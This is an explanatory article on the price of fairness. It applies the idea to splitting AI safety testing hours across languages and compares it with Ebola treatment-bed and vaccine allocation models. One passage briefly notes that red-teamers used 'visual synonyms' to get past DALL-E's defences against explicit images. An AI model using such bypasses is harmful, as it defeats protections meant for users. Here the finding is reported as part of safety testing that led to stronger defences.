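# The price of fairness in dividing AI safety testing among languages and user groups

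## What is being shared out, and what would a fair share be?

Safety testing means finding and measuring harmful behaviour in AI models, such as helping with a fraud, giving away private data or coaching someone in violence. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do much of this testing before a release, and government institutes and university groups do some too. Testing takes staff time, written prompts, computing and money. No developer has enough of these to examine a model closely in every language its users speak, so somebody decides, deliberately or by default, how much testing each language and user group gets.

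An obvious way to divide safety testing fairly is in proportion to each group's size. A 2021 modelling study of the West African Ebola epidemic found that dividing treatment beds this way raised total harm. The same could be true of safety testing, but nobody seems to have measured it yet.

Suppose a developer has 6,000 tester hours to spend before launching a chatbot in three languages, A, B and C. A has 500 million speakers, B 300 million and C 200 million, but the developer expects 8 million users in A, 1.5 million in B and only 0.5 million in C. Without any testing, the chatbot would behave harmfully in 0.1% of conversations in A, 0.4% in B and 1.2% in C. If each user has one conversation a week, that makes 8,000, 6,000 and 6,000 harmful conversations, or 20,000 in all, each week. These figures are made up, but they show how differently reasonable people could divide the hours.

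### What an hour of testing buys

Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully so that its developer can fix the fault. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes what the company wants from outside testers: new risks, attacks that defeat existing safeguards, specialist knowledge (such as law, medicine or regional politics) and an independent opinion. Testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that "visual synonyms" could get past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and the company strengthened those defences before deploying the system. Such findings can also become automated tests for later models.

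In a safety evaluation, testers give a model a fixed set of prompts and measure its failure rate, or how often it behaves harmfully. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this differs from red-teaming. A fixed set of prompts makes it easy to compare models, while red-teaming takes much more human effort but can find harms that nobody had thought to test for.

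Neither activity reduces harm unless someone fixes the problems it finds. At Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the remedies, sometimes over several rounds of testing and fixing. A measured failure rate also shows where the next hour of testing might do the most good.

Much of this effort is tied to one language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports an exercise in which AI safety institutes and other government offices, including those of Singapore, Japan and Kenya, tested two models in ten languages. The English test sets held 699 prompts. For the other nine languages, the institutes translated these prompts or checked machine translations, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, and then had people judge whether each of the models' answers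 was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Another language model also graded the answers, but not reliably enough to replace the human readers. Time spent checking Telugu translations and reading Telugu answers can't be spent on Korean. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, identifies a tighter limit on testing whether a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which requires people with both native fluency and expert knowledge. Such people are scarce in any language.

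Some costs do not divide this way. A developer pays once for the original prompts and the testing software. A repair made in one language may also work in others, which is called transfer. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that safety training given only in English carried over "surprisingly well" to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch in one family of Microsoft models. The division of hours matters less when transfer is stronger, and the three-language example does not account for transfer.

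### Rival shares of the same hours

To compare the rules by their results, the example also assumes that every 1,000 hours of testing in a language, with the fixes that follow, halves the failure rate in that language. "Risk" in the table means the number of harmful conversations expected before any testing.

| Rule | Hours for A | Hours for B | Hours for C | Harmful conversations left per week |
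|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| In proportion to speakers | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 5,330 |
| In proportion to users | 4,800 | 900 | 300 | 8,380 |
| In proportion to risk | 2,400 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 4,960 |
| A minimum of 1,000 each, the rest by users | 3,400 | 1,450 | 1,150 | 5,660 |
| Equal remaining harm per user | 140 | 2,140 | 3,720 | 9,090 |
| Least-harm allocation | 2,280 | 1,860 | 1,860 | 4,950 |

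Other starting figures would put the rules in another order. The totals matter less here than the reasons someone might give for each row.

Equal division gives every language the same share of testing, however many people speak it. The institutes' exercise came close to this by using the same prompt sets for nearly every language. Proportional allocation counts people equally, so each group's share of the effort matches its share of the population or of the users. The two methods give very different results where languages differ a lot in size. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) lists speaker numbers for India's 22 scheduled languages and English. If a developer divided 6,000 hours of testing equally among these 23 languages, each would get about 260. In proportion to speakers, Hindi, with 692 million, would get about 2,650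 hours, and Bodo, with 1.6 million, would get six.

There is a continuous range between these positions. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) weight each language by raising its number of speakers to a power τ and dividing by the sum of these powers over all languages. With τ = 1 the weights are proportional to population, and with τ = 0 every language has the same weight. The paper uses the weights to score how well language technology serves the world, but the same formula can divide testing hours. At τ = 0.5, languages A, B and C would get 2,490, 1,930 and 1,580 hours. The paper finds that τ changes which languages take priority. Population weights favour further work on Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, intermediate weights bring up languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and near-equal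 weights favour the languages of very small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

"In proportion to size" is also ambiguous, because size can mean the number of speakers or the number of users. In the table, that choice changes the total by about 3,000 harmful conversations a week. Counting users directs effort to the people exposed to the model. But people tend to avoid a product that works badly in their language, so user numbers partly reflect past neglect, and a developer who allocates effort by them may prolong that neglect.

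Dividing testing by risk avoids that problem but requires knowing the risks first. The Frontier Model Forum recommends risk-based coverage and lists factors to consider, including speaker population, low-resource status (little digital text and few labelled data), regional threat activity and the chance that attackers will exploit a weakly tested language. None of these is a failure rate, and guesses about failure rates based on them can be wrong. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, contrary to the usual expectation.

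Guaranteeing a minimum requires less knowledge. The Forum suggests tiers of coverage, with a "minimum safety floor" for low-resource languages. How high to set the floor is a separate question, since each hour of testing it guarantees comes out of another language's share.

Under equal remaining harm, the developer divides the testing hours so that every user faces the same failure rate afterwards, about 0.09% in the example. This allocation results in the most total harm of any in the table, because A, with four-fifths of the users, goes almost untested. If the aim is equal harm per language rather than per user, the least-harm allocation already achieves it, with about 1,650 harmful conversations left in each language. That result depends on the halving assumption and would not hold under a different one.

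### Shares of effort and shares of benefit

Proportional allocation is different from proportional fairness, a term from economics and network engineering. Under proportional fairness, as Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis explain in *The Price of Fairness*, moving resources from one party to another is justified if the gainer's benefit rises by a larger percentage than the loser's falls. For the usual well-behaved problems, the allocation that passes this test against every alternative maximises the sum of the logarithms of the parties' benefits.

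The result can be very different from proportional shares. Suppose for simplicity that each language's benefit is proportional to its hours, and start by sharing the hours in proportion to users, which gives A 4,800, B 900 and C 300. Moving 100 hours from A to C reduces A's benefit by about 2% and raises C's by 33%, so the move is justified. Further moves are justified until each language has 2,000 hours. Group size has no effect, because multiplying a group's benefit by its number of users only adds a constant to the logarithm, which does not change where the maximum lies. Bertsimas and colleagues call shares in proportion to prior claims "Aristotle's equity principle" and set it aside as a different kind of problem. Their limits on the price of fairness apply to proportional fairness and to max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, but not to proportional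 allocation.

Rules also differ in what they equalise. Input equity judges fairness by the resources each group receives, while outcome equity judges it by the harm each group still faces. If each language in the example gets 2,000 hours of testing, the failure rates for A, B and C fall to 0.025%, 0.1% and 0.3%. Despite the equal inputs, a user of C is still twelve times as likely as a user of A to meet harmful behaviour, the same ratio as before the testing. Khanuja and colleagues focus on outcomes. They measure how unequally language technology performs across languages with the Gini coefficient, which is best known from studies of income. It is 0 when the technology works equally well in every language and approaches 1 when it works in only one.

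Inputs are far easier to check than outcomes. Anyone with the accounts can add up hours, but comparing outcomes requires reliable failure rates in every language, and measuring those uses part of the same testing budget. Equal inputs can still mislead. Vij and colleagues warn that literal translation is not enough. For example, an English name left in a translated prompt mixes two languages and weakens the test, so 699 prompts in Telugu may test a model less thoroughly than 699 in English.

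Language is only one way to group users. A developer could also group them by country, age, sex or education, and Ahmad and colleagues list most of these, along with languages spoken, as things to consider when putting together a team of testers. Groups can overlap. Khanuja and colleagues add together first-, second- and third-language speakers, so one person in India may count towards three languages. Speakers of the same language can also be served unequally. Blasi and colleagues found that question-answering systems served speakers of coastal Swahili in Tanzania about 10% less well than speakers in Kenya. A developer could therefore give Swahili its proportional share of testing and still be unfair by country if it spent that whole share on Kenyan usage.

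### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the fraction of the maximum total benefit that is lost when a fairness rule replaces the division that achieves that maximum. In the example, the benefit is harm prevented. The least-harm allocation cuts harmful conversations from 20,000 a week to 4,950, preventing 15,050. Division by users prevents 11,620, so its price of fairness is (15,050 − 11,620) / 15,050, or about 23%.

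The price of fairness can be zero but never negative, because the least-harm allocation is by definition the best of all the ways to divide the budget, and every fairness rule picks one of those ways. It is therefore expected that proportional allocation leaves more total harm than the best division, and this alone is no great objection to it. The size of the loss matters more. In the table, the price is about 0.3% for equal shares and about 27% for equal remaining harm per user.

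A fairer rule would replace current practice, which tilts strongly towards English. Nobody currently uses the least-harm allocation, which would require knowing every failure rate and how fast testing lowers it. *Anecdoctoring* (2025), a paper on automated red-teaming, describes the practice as disproportionately English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that most safety training methods and evaluations were designed with high-resource languages in mind, especially English. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) notes that many languages with millions of users appear in only one set of test questions. This pattern probably follows the supply of testers and ready-made prompts more than any estimate of harm. The tilt might still be roughly right, because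 English also has a great many users. If it is not, a fairer rule could lower total harm compared with today, though not by as much as the least-harm allocation would.

*Towards More Equitable Question Answering Systems* (Debnath et al., 2021) studied a similar problem with training data, comparing ways to divide a fixed budget of 4,500 examples among languages. An even split across eight languages gave higher average accuracy than the more concentrated splits tested, and it cut the gap between the best- and worst-served languages from around 30 percentage points to less than 12.

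## What did the Ebola study find, and how firm is it?

The Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016 in Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia was the largest in history, with more than 28,600 cases and 11,325 deaths. Treatment centres were one of the main ways to control it, because they isolate patients as well as caring for them, but there were too few beds. *A multi-stage stochastic programming approach to epidemic resource allocation with equity considerations* (Yin and Büyüktahtakın, 2021) models how an international body such as the World Health Organization (WHO) could best have divided a fixed sum for such centres among the three countries. It then adds fairness rules and measures how infections and deaths change.

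### How the model works

The model sorts the people of each region into six compartments: susceptible, infected, treated, recovered, dead but not yet buried (the paper calls this "funerals") and buried. Susceptible people catch Ebola from infected people in the community or from bodies at traditional funerals. Infected people without a bed recover or die at fixed rates, and they infect others in the meantime. The number who enter treatment in each period is the number of infected people or the number of free beds, whichever is smaller.

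A 50-bed centre costs $598,500 to open and a 100-bed centre $1,077,300. Treating one patient costs another $13,860 every two weeks. The budget has to cover both the centres and the treatment.

The three countries form six regions: Upper, Middle and Lower Guinea, Northern and Southern Liberia, and all of Sierra Leone. People move between regions of the same country but not across the national borders, which the governments had closed. The plan covers 16 weeks from 30 August 2014, in eight two-week stages.

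Planners could not have known at the start how fast Ebola would spread, so in the model the community transmission rate can be low, medium or high at each of eight stages, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. This gives 3⁸ = 6,561 scenarios. A solver searches for the plan with the least expected harm across all of them. Harm is defined as new infections plus funerals, so a person who catches Ebola and dies counts twice.

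To check the model, the researchers entered the centres that actually opened and compared the model's case numbers with WHO records. The model's numbers were on average 5% too high in Sierra Leone, 13% too high in Liberia and 21% too high in Guinea. A statistical test found no significant difference, but with only 16 weeks of data it could easily have missed a real one.

### Three fairness rules

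Each rule limits a gap between regions to a tolerance, k. In the formulas, uᵣ is the population of region r, and u is the total population of all six regions. Cᵣ is the expected number of beds in region r, summed over the stages, and C is the total for all regions. Iᵣ and I are the corresponding numbers of infected people.

Capacity equity compares each region's share of the beds with its share of the population:

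|Cᵣ/C − uᵣ/u| ≤ k

With k = 0, beds are allocated in exact proportion to population, which is a form of input equity. With k = 0.05, Sierra Leone, which had 26% of the population, must get between 21% and 31% of the beds.

Infection equity compares each region's share of the infections with its share of the population:

|Iᵣ/I − uᵣ/u| ≤ k

Prevalence equity compares infections per inhabitant in each region with infections per inhabitant overall:

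|Iᵣ/uᵣ − I/u| ≤ k

The infection and prevalence rules are both forms of outcome equity. They let the planner divide the beds in any way that brings the regions' infection levels close enough together.

### What it cost to share beds by population

With a budget of $24 million and no fairness rule, the solver's plan resulted in 10,995 infections and funerals. With the capacity rule at k = 0.05, the total was 12,769, or 1,774 (about 16%) more. Loosening the rule lowered the total, and above k = 0.4 the rule made no noticeable difference.

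This 16% is the rise in remaining harm. The price of fairness is a different figure, which divides the same 1,774 by the harm that the best plan prevents. It was below 16% if more than about 22,000 infections and funerals would have occurred without any treatment.

The starting data show why the capacity rule was expensive.

| | Guinea | Sierra Leone | Liberia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10.7 million (56%) | 4.9 million (26%) | 3.4 million (18%) |
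| Infected people at the start | 218 (14%) | 604 (40%) | 685 (45%) |
| Share of the money with no fairness rule | 19% | 65% | 16% |
| Money per initial case | $21,000 | $25,700 | $5,700 |
| Growth of an untreated outbreak every two weeks | 42% | 45% | 29% |

Guinea had more than half the people but only one in seven of the initial cases. Under the capacity rule, its three regions together needed at least 41% of the beds, and Sierra Leone could have at most 31%. Yin and Büyüktahtakın report that the three countries received roughly equal amounts of money. Many of Guinea's beds were probably empty, since an empty bed costs nothing beyond opening the centre. The extra harm fell mainly on Sierra Leone, while infections and funerals in Guinea and Liberia changed only slightly.

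Sharing the money by case counts would not have produced the best plan either. The paper attributes Sierra Leone's large share to its many initial infections, but Liberia began with more cases and received only a quarter as much money.

The speed of spread is a better explanation. The table's growth rates come from the paper's equations, using its average rates of transmission, death, recovery and burial and assuming no treatment. Each untreated case led to more later cases in Sierra Leone than in Liberia, so a bed in Sierra Leone prevented more harm. The countries rank in the same order by money per initial case as by growth rate. However, the paper's appendix also gives a higher set of transmission rates. With the midpoints of these rates, the outbreak grows every two weeks by 62% in Guinea, 56% in Sierra Leone and 50% in Liberia, so Liberia is still the slowest but Guinea overtakes Sierra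 Leone.

In the scenario where transmission stayed high throughout, the plan with no fairness rule gave no money to Liberia, the country with the most initial cases. Yin and Büyüktahtakın introduced the fairness rules to prevent results like this.

### Were equal outcomes really free?

The infection and prevalence rules barely changed the budget or the total harm. Yin and Büyüktahtakın conclude that their model already balances infections among the regions without these rules, but the published figures do not support this. If they were right, a planner could have outcome equity with almost no change in the budget or total harm, and would only need to avoid input equity.

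With no fairness rule, the gap between a country's share of infections and its share of population was 42 percentage points in Guinea, 4 in Sierra Leone and 38 in Liberia. These gaps imply that Liberia, with 18% of the people, had about 56% of the infections, while Guinea, with 56% of the people, had about 14%.

The infection rule changed little because the researchers only tried loose versions of it, with the tolerance k set at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The formula applies to each of the six regions, but the reported gaps are for whole countries. Guinea's gap of 0.42 works out to an average of 0.14 for each of its three regions, and Liberia's 0.38 to an average of 0.19 for each of its two. A tolerance of 0.3 or 0.4 therefore probably had no effect, and 0.2 had little. The solving times fit this explanation, since the runs at 0.3 and 0.4 took about two hours, the same as the run with no rule.

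The run at k = 0.2 stopped after ten hours with an optimality gap of 29%, meaning that the true best plan could improve on the solver's plan by up to 29%. With a gap that wide, the price of fairness could be substantial or zero. The paper reports no run of the infection rule at k = 0.05, the tolerance at which the capacity rule had a high price of fairness.

The prevalence rule has a different problem, which is that its reported limits don't fit its results. The researchers report values of k between 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁸, but the gaps with no rule were thousands of times larger, between 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.2 × 10⁻³. Limits that strict would have required almost exactly the same number of infections per inhabitant everywhere, so either the plan would have changed completely or no plan would have satisfied the rule. Yet the results hardly changed. The reported gaps are probably correct, because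 they match the gaps for the infection rule if there were about 11,000 infections in total. The limits are more likely to be misprinted or in different units. These runs therefore give no evidence of how much equal outcomes would have worsened the overall result.

### Why the 16% is only approximate

The run with the tight capacity rule also stopped early. After 20 hours its optimality gap was 7%, so there might be a plan that obeyed the rule and did up to 7% better. The run without the rule had almost no gap. On this count alone, the published comparison may overstate how much the rule worsened the plan.

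Taking 7% off the 12,769 would not correct the figure, because the solver was minimising something else. Its objective adds up the following quantity over all stages j and all regions, averaged over the scenarios:

(Iⱼ₊₁ − Iⱼ) + Fⱼ₊₁

Here I is the number of infected people without a bed and F is the number of unburied dead. The first part is the change in I from one stage to the next, although the paper describes it as new infections. Suppose that I is 100 at the start, 300 at the next stage and 150 at the one after. The changes are +200 and −150, which add up to 50, although at least 200 people caught the disease. Over the whole 16 weeks, the changes add up to the final value of I minus its initial value. People who fell ill and then recovered, died or found a bed are therefore not counted in this part.

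At $24 million, the lowest value of the objective was 2,207, but the reported total was 10,995 infections and funerals. The solver therefore searched for plans with few untreated people at the end and few unburied dead along the way. Another plan could have had a lower reported total, with or without the capacity rule, so the rule's true effect could be above or below 16%.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The rule moved beds from Sierra Leone, where untreated cases were multiplying quickly, to a country with few patients to fill them. Infections and deaths in Sierra Leone rose, as one would expect.

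### What later epidemic models add

The closest check is a study of animals. In *Effectiveness and equity of vaccination strategies against Rift Valley fever*, Tennant, Cardinale and colleagues (2025) modelled a virus that infects cattle, sheep and goats on the four islands of the Comoros archipelago. They compared dividing vaccine doses in proportion to each island's livestock with the division that prevented the most infections overall.

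| Animals vaccinated each year | Infections prevented, proportional doses | Infections prevented, best division | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.0% | 14.8% | 19% |
| 30% | 58.0% | 63.8% | 9% |

Proportional doses did worse at every vaccination level the researchers tried, although the ranges of their simulation results overlap. At 30% vaccination, they led to 16% more infections than the best division, the same increase as in the Ebola study, but the price of fairness was only 9%.

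Tennant and colleagues also tested a form of max-min fairness, dividing the doses to prevent as large a share of infections as possible on the island that benefited least. This prevented fewer infections in total than the best division, but more than dividing doses in proportion to population. At 5% vaccination, the best division prevented 77% of infections on Anjouan and only 4% on Grande Comore, while the max-min division prevented 21% and 9%. Here, a fairness rule based on outcomes therefore prevented more infections than one based on population, a difference the Ebola study could not establish.

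In other models, proportional shares do as well as unequal ones, or nearly so. In *Comparative performance of between-population vaccine allocation strategies with applications for emerging pandemics*, Joshi, Rumpler and colleagues (2023) simulated two populations sharing a limited stock of vaccine. In most of the realistic settings they tried, doses in proportion to population did about as well as unequal shares or better, a result they cite in support of the European Commission's division of COVID-19 vaccines among its member countries. They also point out that an unequal division requires information that planners rarely have during an epidemic, such as how many people are already immune, and can do worse than proportional shares if the planners are wrong.

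This does not contradict the Ebola result, because the starting conditions were so different. In most of Joshi and colleagues' simulations, the two populations had the same transmission rate and the same fraction of people infected at the start, so need was already in proportion to population. When the researchers made some of one population immune beforehand, the best division favoured that population, which needed fewer doses to reach herd immunity, the level at which an outbreak dies out.

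*Optimizing Spatio-Temporal Allocation of the COVID-19 Vaccine Under Different Epidemiological Landscapes* has similarly mixed results. In two of its four scenarios, proportional shares were close to the best in most cases. In another scenario with little vaccine, the plan that minimised symptomatic infections favoured the higher-risk areas, while the plan that minimised deaths was close to proportional.

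Fairness rules that allocate resources by need seem to worsen overall results very little. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Efficient and Implementable Contact Tracing* (2021) divided a limited number of isolation requests among age groups in two Virginia counties, in proportion to how many people in each group had been in contact with a known case. Total infections were not statistically significantly different from those with no fairness rule.

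Büyüktahtakın later helped develop a model with a rule of this kind. In *A Multi-echelon Demand-driven Supply Chain Model for Proactive Optimal Control of Epidemics*, Jozani, Sageer and colleagues (2025) studied how to distribute COVID-19 vaccine in the United States, using an index of each region's vulnerability instead of its population. They report that fairer allocation also improved overall efficiency. This cannot be an improvement over the least-harm plan, but their comparisons include other fairness rules and the actual US distribution.

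The strictness of the rule matters too. In *Learning Fair Policies for Infectious Diseases Mitigation using Path Integral Control* (2025), which models disease control in several regions, a mild penalty on unfairness improved relative fairness by 20% at virtually no extra cost. Penalties up to five times as strong still added little to the cost, although there was a clear trade-off between cost and fairness overall. *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling* (2025) considers two groups with enough vaccine for 20% of the population. Making outcomes more equal raised the total burden of disease only when the weight on equality was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Ebola study's tight capacity rule was at the strict end, allowing each region's share of beds to differ from its share of the population by only five percentage points.

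Two recent papers do not settle the matter. *Network-Based Multi-Layer Model Using Machine Learning for Optimal Vaccine Prioritization* (2026) states that a plan generally cannot achieve the most equal vaccination rates, the best epidemic control and the lowest cost all at once. This is a claim about the structure of the problem, not a measurement. In *Risk-Averse Multi-Stage Stochastic Programming to Optimizing Vaccine Allocation and Treatment Logistics*, Yin and Büyüktahtakın (2021) extended their model to the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Most resources again went to regions with many infections relative to their population, but the paper examined vaccines and the risk of extreme scenarios, not fairness rules.

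### What made the rule expensive

The capacity rule made the response much less effective, first because need was distributed so differently from population. Guinea's share of the population was four times its share of the initial cases, while Liberia's share of the cases was two and a half times its share of the population. If cases had been spread in proportion to population and had multiplied at the same rate everywhere, the rule would have changed little.

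Leaving a patient without a bed also harmed many other people. Without treatment, one infection in Sierra Leone would have grown to about 17 after 16 weeks at the paper's average rates. But contagion does not always count against proportional shares. When Joshi and colleagues let their two populations infect each other, proportional shares quickly became the best choice, because each population's outbreak then depended on the other's.

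Finally, money was short. Spent entirely on treatment, with nothing for opening centres, the $24 million would have paid for about 1,730 patients for two weeks, and 1,507 people were infected on the first day. With no fairness rule, Sierra Leone received 97% of a $12 million budget, 65% of $24 million and 45% of what the plan spent from $48 million. Its share fell towards 26%, its share of the population, as the budget grew, which suggests that the price of fairness under a proportional rule would be lower when money is plentiful. Yin and Büyüktahtakın state that the price of fairness is high with both tight and ample budgets, but they give results for the fairness rules only at $24 million.

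## When does a fairness rule raise the total, and by how much?

The Ebola and livestock studies each measured the effect of a fairness rule for one disease and a few budgets. Bertsimas and colleagues looked for limits on that effect that would hold for almost any resource. Their motivating case was air traffic. Delays cost US airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008, and researchers had published many scheduling methods that would cut the total. Most were never used, apparently because they would have left some airlines worse off. A planner who wants every airline to accept a schedule needs to know how much of the saving would be lost by making it fair.

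### Ceilings for two fairness rules

The formal definition starts from the set U of all outcomes that the planner could bring about. Each outcome lists the benefits u₁, u₂, …, uₙ that go to the n groups. SYSTEM is the largest total benefit of any outcome in U, and FAIR is the total for the outcome that the fairness rule picks. Then

price of fairness = (SYSTEM − FAIR) / SYSTEM

Bertsimas and colleagues proved how large this can get under two main assumptions. One is that U is convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable outcomes is achievable too. This usually holds when the planner can divide the resource finely and each extra unit does no more good than the last. The other is that every group has the same maximum benefit, which is what it would get if the planner cared about that group alone. The price of fairness is then at most

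1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

| Number of groups | Ceiling, proportional fairness | Ceiling, max-min fairness | Ceiling for either rule if maximum benefits can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% | 90% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% | 99% |

The price of fairness is 81% in one example of a communication network. The network has ten links in a line, each able to carry one unit of traffic. Ten short connections use one link each, and 90 long connections use all ten. Serving only the short connections gives the largest total, ten units. Proportional fairness gives each short connection a tenth of a unit and each long one a hundredth, for a total of 1.9. The loss is so large because each unit sent over a long connection displaces ten units of short traffic.

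Few real problems look like this, and the ceilings should not be read as forecasts, because they depend only on the number of groups and not on needs, costs or budgets. In the three-language example, both rules would give equal shares, for which the price of fairness was about 0.3%, while the ceilings for a case like that are about 20% and 29%.

Those last two ceilings come from *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023), which gives the exact worst case for proportional fairness. Bertsimas and colleagues had found it only when √n is a whole number. The ceiling for two groups drops from 8.6% to 6.7%, while the ceiling for ten barely changes and the one for 100 stays the same.

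The paper's treatment of unequal maximum benefits matters more for safety testing. When a benefit figure only expresses how much a group likes an outcome, the planner can rescale the figures so that every group's maximum is 1. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* points out that the planner cannot do this when benefits have a real common unit, such as years of life gained from transplants or minutes of flight delay. Harmful conversations prevented are also a common unit, and testing in one language may prevent far more of them than testing in another. With unequal maximums, the ceiling on the price of both rules rises to 1 − 1/n, as in the table's last column. The price approaches this ceiling when one group holds nearly all the possible benefit but gets only 1/n of its own maximum, which is the minimum both rules guarantee each group.

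Without convexity, there is no useful upper bound on the price of fairness. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of a planner who can either give everything to one of two parties, who then gets a benefit of 1, or split it equally, which gives each party a tiny benefit ε. Max-min fairness requires the split, so the price is 1 − 2ε, which is almost the entire benefit. This happens with a resource that is useless below some minimum amount.

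### Shares set by population

None of these ceilings applies to proportional allocation, because a group's share of the population need have no connection with what it can gain. A simple case shows how bad this can be. Suppose that returns are constant, so that each hour of effort in a group prevents the same amount of harm, v, as the hour before. Suppose also that all the preventable harm falls on one group, which makes up a share w of the population. With a budget of B hours, the least-harm allocation spends everything on that group and prevents vB. Proportional allocation spends only wB there and prevents wvB. The price of fairness is

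(vB − wvB) / vB = 1 − w

If the group is 1% of the population, proportional allocation loses 99% of the achievable benefit. This can happen even with only two groups, where proportional fairness and max-min fairness never lose more than half.

The same reasoning works when every group has some preventable harm. If an hour in group i prevents vᵢ and the group's population share is wᵢ, the price is

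1 − (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / v_max

where v_max is the return in the group where an hour does the most good. The fraction compares the average return, weighted by population, with the best return. Take two groups with 90% and 10% of the population, and let an hour in the smaller group prevent three times as much harm. The average return is 1.2 times that of the larger group and the best is 3 times, so proportional allocation loses 60%.

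Constant returns are a harsh assumption because the planner can put the whole budget into one group without running out of easy gains. If the benefit grew with the square root of the hours instead, the loss in the one-group case would be 1 − √w, which is 68% instead of 90% for a group with 10% of the population. If the group's proportional share were enough to prevent all its harm, the loss would be zero.

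### When a fair share costs nothing

The marginal return of a group is the harm that one more hour of testing would prevent there. If it is higher in group C than in group A, moving an hour from A to C lowers total harm. If marginal returns are equal in every group, and returns diminish as hours are added, no move lowers total harm, so a fairness rule that picks this division does not raise it. The least-harm division may also give a group nothing, if its first hour would prevent less harm than an hour elsewhere.

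Proportional allocation equalizes marginal returns when the groups are alike per head. Suppose a group with Nᵢ people and rᵢ hours gains Nᵢ × f(rᵢ/Nᵢ), where f is the same for every group. Its marginal return is f′(rᵢ/Nᵢ), the slope of f, which depends only on hours per person. Proportional allocation gives every group the same hours per person, so the slopes are equal. Joshi and colleagues' vaccine simulations were often close to this condition.

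The condition can hold even when groups suffer unequal harm. If one group has three times the harm per person, but an hour of testing removes only a third as large a fraction of it, the returns are the same. A group with more harm can also have lower returns, as Liberia did in the Ebola model.

A fairness rule that departs only slightly from the best division lowers the total very little, because the first hour it moves goes to a group where it does nearly as much good. As the rule moves more hours, the gap between the groups' returns widens, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best division. If returns change smoothly, a rule that is twice as far from the best division lowers the total by about four times as much.

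### When nobody knows the need in advance

A planner usually has to divide a resource before knowing who will need it. Donahue and Kleinberg (2019), in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, studied how this uncertainty affects the price of fairness. In their model, the planner knows only the probability of each level of need in each group. The efficient plan serves the largest expected number of people. A fair plan gives everyone in need the same chance of being served, regardless of group. This rule is closer to outcome equity than to shares by population.

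Their opening example has two villages and two generators, each able to restore power to one house. In a given week, storms cut power to two houses in village A with probability 40%, and to three houses in village B with probability 70%. Otherwise, no house in that village loses power.

| Generators in A | Generators in B | Houses served per week, on average | Chance of help in A | Chance of help in B |
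|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 0% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 100% | 0% |

Sending both generators to B serves the most houses but never helps anyone in A. Giving each village one generator is the fairest of the three plans, and its price of fairness is about 21%. If the planner could divide the generators' time between the villages, assigning 0.8 generators to A and 1.2 to B would give every house in need the same 40% chance of being served. That plan would serve 1.16 houses a week, and its price of fairness would be 17%.

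In this model, an extra unit of the resource helps only if more people turn out to need it than the existing units can serve. The marginal return in a group is therefore the probability that need exceeds supply, and the efficient plan makes this probability equal across groups. Donahue and Kleinberg proved that the efficient plan is also perfectly fair when every group's need follows the same continuous distribution, scaled to the group's average. For example, if group B's need is distributed like twice group A's, giving B twice the resources gives the two groups the same chance of being served and the same chance of a shortage. Exponential distributions have this property, as do Weibull distributions (a family often used for failures and extreme events) with the same shape parameter.

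The loss from fairness can be larger under other distributions. For one family of power laws, which allow occasional very large needs, Donahue and Kleinberg found an upper limit on the loss that depends only on the number of groups. For two groups, the limit is 67%. When they calculated the price for particular power laws, the efficient plan often served only about 1.1 times as many people as the fair one, a loss of about 9%.

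If every patient must have exactly the same chance of treatment, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100% for general distributions of need. The proof uses two groups with the same average need. For example, suppose that nine people fall ill in one region on half of all days, while 81 people fall ill in another region on one day in 18. Both regions average 4.5 patients a day. There are enough staff to treat nine patients a day, and the planner must post them in advance. Posting everyone to the first region treats an average of 4.5 patients a day. Giving every patient the same chance requires posting 90% of the staff to the second region, where they are idle on 17 days out of 18. That plan treats an average of only 0.9 patients a day, a loss of 80%. The loss gets closer to 100% as the surges in the second region become rarer and larger.

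Allowing some inequality limits the loss. If the chance of being served may differ between groups by up to α, and the planner can divide the resource finely, the loss is at most 1 − α. This is still a weak bound for a strict rule, since a tolerance of ten percentage points allows a loss of up to 90%.

A more useful guarantee covers groups whose need is fairly predictable. *Fair Resource Allocation for Demands with Sharp Lower Tail Inequalities* (Mettanant and Fakcharoenphol, 2021) examines dividing a resource in proportion to each group's average need. If each group's need falls more than a fraction ε below its average with probability at most δ, this rule serves at least 1 − ε − δ of the largest possible number of people, and the chances of being served differ between groups by less than ε + δ. With ε = 10% and δ = 1%, the rule serves at most 11% fewer people than the maximum.

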